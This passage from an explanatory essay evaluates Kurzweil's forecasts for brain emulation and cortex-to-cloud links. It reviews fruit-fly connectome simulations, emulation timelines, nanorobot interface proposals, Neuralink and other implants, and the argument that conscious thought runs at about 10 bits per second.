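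Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a more careful attempt in October, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran the female map with the constants from Shiu's model and tested 15 pathways of known function against criteria written down beforehand. Seven passed fully. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input generally worked. One that did not work was the last link in the escape reflex, where a large neuron called the giant fiber triggers a jump. In living flies, the giant fiber drives the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through an electrical contact that the map leaves out. The simulated motor neuron responded only after the group added that contact by hand.

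In a simulated body, the model reached 95% of the odor sources in a set of arenas with obstacles. It reached only 18% after the group rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. This seemed to show that the model's success depended on the fly's own wiring.

The next month, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this experiment in *The cyborg fly* and traced the navigation to a rule the programmers had written. The network contributed a single number for how attractive or repellent the odor was. Rewiring the network corrupts that number, so the rule stops steering the fly toward the odor. The test with the random network therefore showed only that the number depended on the wiring, not that the wiring computed a route.

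Muñoz Arias also ran both maps in bodies with simulated muscles and motors. With no added controllers, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis, and a leg resisted when something pushed it. The leg reflex appeared in 39 of 40 combinations of map and leg actuator. But the fly could not hold itself up, coordinate six legs or fly stably. The leg circuits produced a rhythm only in a version of the model that replaced spikes with smooth firing rates. Simulating the wiring down to the motor neurons has added reflexes and some rhythms, but engineers still have to supply the coordination.

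### Learning and individuality

Making a fly walk is a weak test of an emulation because many wrong models can pass it. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's outputs on the complexity of its behavior, personality traits, how well it handles situations outside the data used to fit it, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. They also want modelers to check how a model responds when particular neurons are activated or silenced. Shiu's experiments are the best example of such a check so far. A model that has only memorized normal behavior should fail this test, because normal behavior doesn't show what happens when a given neuron stops working.

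Learning is harder to test. Minnick and colleagues added one learning rule to their simulated fly, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a center for odor memory. After training, the fly turned away from an odor it had previously approached. But in the unmodified network, 68% of the mushroom body's main cells responded to an odor, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. The learning became specific to a single odor only after the group cut one class of synapse to 15% of the strength inferred from the map. This is progress, but an animal has many kinds of synapse that change in different ways, over periods from less than a second to a lifetime.

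Reflexes reveal almost nothing about individuality. When Muñoz Arias randomly swapped connections among neurons of the same type, MN9 still responded to sugar, even though the network no longer had any particular fly's exact wiring. Even a difference between two models may not reflect a difference between the animals. When stripes moved around the virtual fly, the male model turned with them in both directions but the female model turned only to the right, probably because the female map has few labeled cell types in the left eye.

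A better test would be to train some flies to avoid an odor, map their brains, and see whether their emulations avoid it while emulations of untrained flies do not. The equivalent test for a person would check for a memory that nobody else has. The Carboncopies Foundation also asks whether a supposed upload has one individual's memories, and whether its internal activity matches the animal's even when the animal is idle.

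Researchers at Stanford have built what they call a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex by training an AI model on recordings from mice watching movie clips (Stanford Medicine, 2025). The model could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos. For one mouse, it also predicted the neurons' types and connections, which the researchers checked against an electron microscopy map of the same tissue. This is a stronger result than a walking fly because the model predicted things it was not trained on. But the training adjusts an artificial network until its outputs match the recordings, without ensuring that the network produces them the way the cortex does. By the definitions of Zanichelli's group, the model is therefore a simulation rather than an emulation, and it covers only one part of the brain.

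The term has other uses. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses it only for a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Shiu has suggested using it for Eon's fly.

### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a person

Zanichelli's group recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly, to find out which biological details a model can leave out. The Allen Institute, where one member of the group works, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years.

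| Animal | Source of the forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish and fruit fly | Allen Institute | 2029 to 2034 |
| Mouse | Eon Systems | By 2028 |
| Human | Allen Institute | A few decades from now |
| Human | Schons | The next few decades |

The early end of the range for the fly looks optimistic. Today's whole-brain fly models treat every neuron as a single point, leave out most learning, and need help to stand. They fall well short of the group's criteria for a minimal emulation. Eight years is easier to believe, since the maps exist and researchers can test predictions in thousands of living flies.

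Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. For the fly, Eon could start from a public map, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The most optimistic estimate for mapping one is five years and $100 million, while Троицкий вариант puts Eon's seed funding at $3.5 million. The company could perhaps run a mouse-sized network by 2028 if it filled in typical connections by rule, as in the mouse cortex that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer, but the network would not be a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

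The forecasts for humans are vaguer. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need roughly a whole data center and an unprecedented amount of money. Schons, who led the 2025 report, has spoken of the next few decades. Neither forecast gives a probability or specifies a test the emulation must pass, so it will be hard to judge later whether either was right.

Both are still much more cautious than Kurzweil, who gave 2035 as an example year for recreating his own brain. Faithfully emulating a particular person by then would require the work to speed up suddenly.

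Such a change could come from AI. Alexander's range for human-level AI is the late 2020s to the 2040s, and most of it falls before "a few decades" have passed. Advanced AI will probably arrive before human emulation, so emulation is an unlikely route to advanced AI. The emulation forecasts are also less reliable if they assume people will do most of the research.

### How much AI could shorten the wait

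Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 when neighboring fields are included. AI systems that did the work of another 5,000 specialists would increase the direct effort more than tenfold.

AI can also do much of the work, including tracing neurons, correcting the maps, writing simulation code, fitting models to recordings and choosing the next experiment. The PATHFINDER system may already have removed most of the proofreading needed to map a mouse brain. If AI did the remaining proofreading too, it would nearly eliminate what used to be the largest cost of a brain map.

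The objection is that much of the remaining work is physical. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain requires about 100 microscope-years of imaging, so imaging a human brain the same way would take about 300,000. Even with microscopes seven times as fast, finishing in one year would take about 43,000 of them. Expansion microscopy might reduce the number considerably, since it uses simpler instruments, but somebody would still have to build those instruments and prepare the tissue.

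More machines can speed up imaging, but they help less with experiments on how synapses change. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so researchers can't use it to image the same synapse twice. They can instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine different cells at different times, but the neurons take months to mature. To check whether an emulation's memories last as long as an animal's, researchers would have to wait as long as the animal's memories last. Detailed simulations of the molecules in a synapse could replace some of these experiments, but researchers would need other experiments to check the simulations.

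Scanning a brain destroys it, so if the scan misses a molecule that turns out to be essential, nobody can scan that brain again. A responsible team would therefore make the whole process work in mice, and probably in monkeys, before scanning a person.

Slow experiments can greatly limit how much time AI saves. Suppose an emulation would take human researchers 30 years, and half of that time goes to work that AI can do 100 times as fast. If the other half consists of experiments that cannot go any faster, the project still takes just over 15 years. If AI could speed up everything equally, it would take less than four months. The actual split is unknown, and AI could also make experiments more efficient by choosing the most informative ones and running many in parallel. With capable AI researchers and a very large budget, an emulation seems possible within a few years but not within a few weeks.

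Cortical uniformity would help most with these slow experiments. If synapses throughout the neocortex change by the same rules, researchers could work out the rules in one area and apply them to the rest of the neocortex. If the rules are also much the same between people, researchers would have to do this only once.

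## Connecting the brain to external computing

The fifth step in Kurzweil's argument is to add more cortex to an existing brain, rather than copy the brain as emulation would. This would require a link that carries signals both ways between living neurons and computers.

### A synthetic neocortex in the cloud

In 2013, Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the blood-cell-sized devices he expects in the 2030s would travel through the capillaries into the brain and act as wireless gateways to the cloud. Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reports that he later said the link would be at the "top layer" of the neocortex. He presumably means the top of his hierarchy, where the modules for irony and beauty are, rather than the outermost of the six layers of tissue.

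Someone doing a complex search could then call up a billion or 10 billion extra recognizers for a few seconds, much as a phone passes a hard job to a data center. Kurzweil thinks adults have filled up their neocortex and must forget things to make room for new ones. Artificial modules would add room, compute faster, have backups and accept downloaded knowledge.

Added modules help only if the cortex can exchange signals with them as it does with its own tissue. The plan relies on uniformity here because, if every area runs the same circuit, engineers could work out the signals in one accessible area and build modules that fit anywhere. But if prefrontal cortex has its own version of the circuit, they would have to design modules specifically for it, and its wiring is the least understood in the cortex.

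But having the same circuit doesn't give neurons the same code. On Kurzweil's own theory, experience determines what each module responds to, so corresponding neurons in two people can represent quite different things. A new module would have to learn what its inputs mean, as the cortex does in childhood, so it is hard to see how someone could borrow 10 billion recognizers for a few seconds. Untrained recognizers would have no knowledge to contribute, and ones trained elsewhere would send signals that the borrower's neurons had never learned to interpret. The borrower could avoid this problem by exchanging questions and answers in words, which a phone already makes possible.

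### A robot for every synapse

Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, worked out a much fuller version of the idea. One of them was at Kurzweil Technologies, and the paper opens with a quotation from Kurzweil's TED talk. They propose three types of robot:

| Robot | Position | Number | Volume of each | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | Inside each neuron, where its spikes start | 86 billion | 10 μm³ | 0.9 cm³ |
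| Gliabot | Inside each glial cell | 85 billion | 10 μm³ | 0.8 cm³ |
| Synaptobot | Next to synapses | 24 to 242 trillion | 0.5 μm³ | 12 to 120 cm³ |

Medical staff would inject the robots, which would travel through the bloodstream to the brain's capillaries, cross into the tissue and move to their cells. A trillion transport robots would deliver the synaptobots, carrying 24 at a time and making about ten trips each. A synaptobot would then move along the neuron's branches at up to a micrometer per second, roughly the speed of the cell's mitochondria. It would record the spikes at its synapse and pass the data to the endoneurobot, which would send it through a network of optical fibers to transmitters near the skull, then to a supercomputer connected to the cloud.

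Martins and colleagues estimate the data flow for a single user at 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second. One of the largest transatlantic cables of the time carried 1.6 × 10^14 bits per second, so each user would need about 345 such cables.

Much of that traffic is avoidable. In the estimate, each synapse receives about 18 spikes a second, but the brain's energy supply suggests an average of one or fewer. Each neuron also sends the same spike to thousands of synapses, so a robot could record it once, at its source. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information in a spike at about 2 bits. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, they produce about 1.7 × 10^11 bits per second, a thousandth of what the cable carries.

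Delay is a harder problem. Martins and colleagues give about 90 milliseconds for a round trip between New York and London, while neighboring neurons exchange signals within a few milliseconds. Light in a fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center would have to be within 1,000 kilometers to return an answer in 10 milliseconds, even if it computed the answer instantly. A module on another continent could send useful results to the cortex, but could not exchange signals with it as quickly as neighboring tissue does.

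The robots would also produce heat. Each synaptobot would carry a processor that performs about 100 million operations a second, so 242 trillion of them at full speed would perform 2.4 × 10^22 operations a second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, Landauer's principle implies that they would give off at least 70 watts, more than three times what the whole brain uses. Letting each robot serve ten synapses would cut the minimum to 7 watts, and the processors could reduce heat further by idling most of the time. But today's AI chips use more than 100 million times as much energy per operation as the minimum for erasing one bit, so the plan requires processors that are vastly more efficient as well as vastly smaller.

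Getting the robots into the brain may also be difficult. The blood-brain barrier, a tight lining of cells in the brain's blood vessels, keeps out about 98% of small molecules. Martins and colleagues cite gaps of half a micrometer in it, but an endoneurobot would be about 2.2 micrometers across. Size alone doesn't rule the robots out, because white blood cells are several times larger and still squeeze through. But to do so, white blood cells have to exchange chemical signals with the vessel wall, and the robots would have to imitate that exchange. At least 90% of the nanoparticles that researchers inject into a vein today end up in other organs instead of the brain.

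At the upper end of the estimate, the synaptobots would take up 9% of the brain's volume, just under the 10% that Robert Freitas, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed as the most an organ could safely hold. Some nerve fibers are narrower than half a micrometer, so a synaptobot might not fit inside them.

Nobody can make such robots yet. They would be built atom by atom from diamond-like material in a "nanofactory" that does not exist. In 2019 Martins and colleagues thought the technology might take 20 to 30 years, so it would arrive between 2039 and 2049. Only the earliest of those dates falls in the 2030s, the decade Kurzweil predicted.

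The closest laboratory technology is "neural dust", ultrasound-powered sensors 10 to 100 micrometers wide. They are generally too wide to pass through a capillary, so surgeons would have to implant them.

Kurzweil's proposal may need far fewer devices than that of Martins and colleagues, because he wants to connect only the top of the hierarchy. The brain already has a link of roughly the right kind in the corpus callosum, where about 200 million fibers join the two hemispheres and let each half of the cortex work with the other.

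### Implants in patients

Neuralink implants threads with 1,024 electrodes in the motor cortex of people with paralysis. When the person tries to move or imagines moving, software turns the neurons' activity into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. The implant has one electrode for about every 195,000 fibers in the corpus callosum. An electrode can record more than one neuron, which narrows the gap a little, but the callosal fibers carry signals both ways and this implant only records. If the number of electrodes per patient grew as fast as laboratory recording has improved since 2008, it would take more than 40 years to match the number of fibers in the corpus callosum.

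The number of patients is growing faster, from a very low base. Neuralink had implanted its device in three people by January 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and in 21 a year later (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). Seven of them had surgery in London in the last three months of 2025 (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). The total reached 26 after about two and a half years of trials (Basenor, *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*).

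According to ElonX's unofficial tally, *Neuralink statistics*, the company's 2023 plans for investors projected 38 people using the implant by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. Only 19 had it by the end of 2025. Musk has promised high-volume production. The head of a competitor, INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief that this realistically means hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands.

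Other companies use different methods. Synchron comes closest to Kurzweil's idea of using the bloodstream. Surgeons thread its mesh tube into a large vein above the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but leaves room for only 16 electrodes. Paradromics makes an array of 421 electrodes that penetrate the cortex, intended first for people who have lost their speech. Merge Labs, a startup OpenAI has funded, hopes to replace electrodes with molecules and ultrasound. Science Corporation's PRIMA implant stimulates cells instead of recording from them. Its 378 light-driven electrodes sit under the retina and activate the surviving cells of people who have lost their central vision.

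The table below compares some reading devices with ordinary ways of communicating. The first two rows come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, and most of the others come from Zheng and Meister. The average typing speed comes from The New York Times (2024). For text, the figures in the last column are based on five characters per word and one bit per character.

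| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers, a headband with no implant | Pointing at targets | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Mouse, same targets | Pointing at targets | 5 to 6 |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech | 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Average typing | 51 words a minute | 4 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
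| Giving a talk | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Opening the skull clearly makes the connection faster. Tesla North reports that able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10 bits per second on the kind of test Neuralink uses. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached about 8 in 2024. Live in the Future reports that the company's speech trial aims for 140 words a minute. That would be close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

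Arbaugh did this with most of his implant not working. Live in the Future reports that 85% of the threads pulled back from the cortex in the first month, leaving roughly 150 working channels. After Neuralink rewrote the software, he became faster than he had been before the threads pulled back. The number of electrodes was not the main limit on moving a cursor, though more should still help with harder tasks such as speech.

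Writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it, and Kurzweil's modules would be useless without it. Devices that write work best close to the sense organs, where engineers know roughly what each signal means. Many deaf people learn to follow speech with a cochlear implant, even though it has only about two dozen electrodes.

Messages written to the cortex have been much simpler. Martins and colleagues describe BrainNet, in which two people watched a game like Tetris and a third, who could not see the screen, had to decide whether to rotate a block. Electrodes on the watchers' scalps picked up their decisions, and magnetic pulses over the third person's visual cortex conveyed each one as a yes or no. Five groups averaged 81% accuracy. No one has shown how to write an idea to the frontal cortex, because nobody knows which pattern of activity would represent it.

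### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology predict that even if engineers overcame these obstacles and gave a healthy person a link with millions of channels, the person would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

Zheng and Meister count only the choices that matter to a task. An expert typist types about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which means the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because it leaves the text unchanged.

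Slow fingers might explain this result, so they also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting to solve it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, which means the champion took in 11.8 bits per second. Another record holder memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, which gives 18 bits per second.

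The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough one. The activities in the survey range from about 5 bits per second, for memorizing binary digits, to 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The survey puts reading at 28 to 45, and a study of speech in 17 languages found 39. Even 50 is far below the 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit.

Musk has said that Neuralink exists to solve "a bandwidth problem", because people cannot communicate fast enough through their fingers. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. People feel their inner life is far richer than anything they can express because they could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, but they will have only one. They argue that a telephone would carry Musk's thoughts just as well as a bundle of electrodes would.

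Several neuroscientists largely agree. Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can bypass the speed limit on conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

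In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, which sells high-bandwidth implants, accepts that people decide slowly but says that engineers still need a detailed recording to find out what they decided. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a license plate, even though the plate number takes up only a few bytes. This is a good argument for more electrodes, but it is not a reason to expect faster thought.

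Angle also argues that a device must convey more information to restore an experience than to complete a task. In Angle's example, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, but the fun lies in aiming and moving. Even a crude description of the player's posture, recorded ten times a second with each of 14 joints in one of ten positions, takes about 465 bits per second. Someone who is blind or paralyzed may want that experience back, and a device that only names the animal and throws the ball will not provide it.

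Zheng and Meister pointed out that patients with retinal implants had all remained legally blind, and suggested that blind people instead use a computer that describes the scene aloud. The PRIMA retinal implant has since let many people with macular degeneration read letters again, which supports Angle's view on restoring a lost sense.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies to do ordinary tasks, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that such a stream exists. Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, but the main brain rhythms run at similar speeds in all of them, perhaps because their muscles also work at similar speeds. If the brain's timing evolved to suit the body, the thoughts behind movements may be no faster than the movements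 themselves.

A better decoder could still save time, for instance by predicting a word before the person has finished trying to say it. But Jiang points out that the brain also activates words a person is only reading, considering or holding back. So the user has to confirm which words to send, and at high speeds that confirmation becomes the bottleneck.

The limit of 10 bits per second is strong evidence against Musk's reason for building a faster link. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's plan, because he wants to improve the thinking that comes before a decision. Parts of the brain exchange information much faster than that limit. The corpus callosum carries about 400 million bits per second if each axon fires once a second and each spike carries 2 bits. Better thinking also needn't increase output. Choosing among 30 legal chess moves conveys only about five bits, whether the player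 is a beginner or a grandmaster. Extra cortex could therefore make someone's choices much better without making them any faster.

### Whether a brain could use more cortex

*From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) proposes something close to Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex, but for repairing brain damage. Serruya describes an orthopedic surgeon whose stroke destroyed parts of the left frontal lobe, insula and basal ganglia. Therapy and nerve stimulation improved the use of his arm, but he still struggles to speak, read and write. A speech implant could not help much, because those devices read from intact speech areas and much of that tissue is gone. Serruya wants to connect the remaining cortex to an external system, made of either electronics or living neurons, that would replace the missing tissue.

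Serruya argues that a faster connection is not the main requirement. Adding ports to a computer does not speed up its processor, and a faster chip will not speed up neurons, which rarely fire more than 200 times a second. In Serruya's view, humans have many more of the brain's repeated circuits than chimpanzees, including cortical columns, and larger association areas to tie them together, but not better eyes or faster fingers.

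Serruya's idea resembles Kurzweil's, except that Serruya expects the brain could not fully use extra cortical columns unless they came with matching loops through the thalamus, basal ganglia, hippocampus and cerebellum. Evolution enlarged these structures along with the cortex, and adding cortex alone might create a bottleneck. Serruya presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, Kurzweil's cloud would need to include more than neocortex.

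Serruya also suggests an experiment. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. While the electrodes are in place, researchers could connect them to different external modules, from simple rules to artificial networks and living tissue, as the patient does everyday tasks. If relaying signals between brain areas works as well as anything else, the brain needed only the connection. If performance improves only when the module does its own computing, external tissue or software can supply something the brain lacks. Such an improvement would be the first direct support for Kurzweil's fifth step.

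Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence is indirect. The ferrets with rewired senses, and blind people who learn to interpret images presented as sound or touch, show that the cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input. Brains also adapt to unfamiliar output. Martins and colleagues describe two monkeys that controlled a virtual arm together through implants, one moving it sideways and the other up and down. Each monkey's brain gradually responded less to the direction that the other monkey controlled. In all these cases, though, the brain used its existing cortex to learn a new sense or tool, so none of them shows a brain moving part of its thinking to new tissue.

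Split-brain patients are a less encouraging comparison, because their intelligence scores do not fall after surgeons disconnect their hemispheres. If each hemisphere loses so little when cut off from billions of well-trained neurons, adding a similar number of untrained ones might bring little benefit. Kurzweil could answer that the two hemispheres largely duplicate each other's abilities, whereas cloud modules could learn new things. The benefit would then depend on what the modules had learned, and their number would matter less than he suggests.

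Downloading skills faces a similar problem. Martins and colleagues imagine injecting the ability to play the piano or perform brain surgery, though they concede that injected facts might not produce understanding. Jiang objects that a pianist's skill is partly a fit between one brain and one pair of hands. A pattern copied from a pianist would have to match the recipient's finger lengths, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the person would still have to practice. Even complete cortical uniformity would not remove that need, because people would still differ in their connections and bodies.

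### The gain without surgery

Kurzweil told O'Keefe that people already have "brain extenders". Anyone with a smartphone can reach most human knowledge in a few keystrokes, and he thinks these devices have made people more intelligent even though almost none of them connect to the body. His point has become considerably stronger since 2013, because AI assistants can now write a program or check a proof, which comes close to the additional thinking he expected the cloud to provide.

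The 10-bit limit makes this alternative look better. A question takes a few dozen words and the answer is often no longer, so a screen and voice can carry most of what a person would ask for. Someone talking to an assistant at 160 words a minute is already about three times as fast as the average typist. An implant that reached Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute would be slower than talking.

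A phone cannot help with mental work that happens without words, such as recognizing a face before thinking to ask who it is, or sensing where a ball will land. Extra cortex might help with these tasks if the brain learned to use it, and this is the best remaining argument for Kurzweil's plan. For a healthy person, however, the benefit is speculative and must be weighed against the risks of putting hardware in the brain. Glasses or earphones that prompt the wearer at the right moment could also provide some of it.

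The balance is different for people who cannot speak or move. Zheng and Meister argue that most people with paralysis can still talk, and could control a computer or robot with a few spoken commands. Angle replies that many of them want to move a robotic arm themselves, and that nobody who can move would let an AI control their body. An implant that produces 62 words a minute is a large improvement for someone who has lost speech as well. Neither a voice assistant nor a speech implant solves the main problem for Serruya's surgeon, because both depend on the language abilities his stroke damaged. Patients like him have the most to gain from extra cortex, if anyone builds a version that works.
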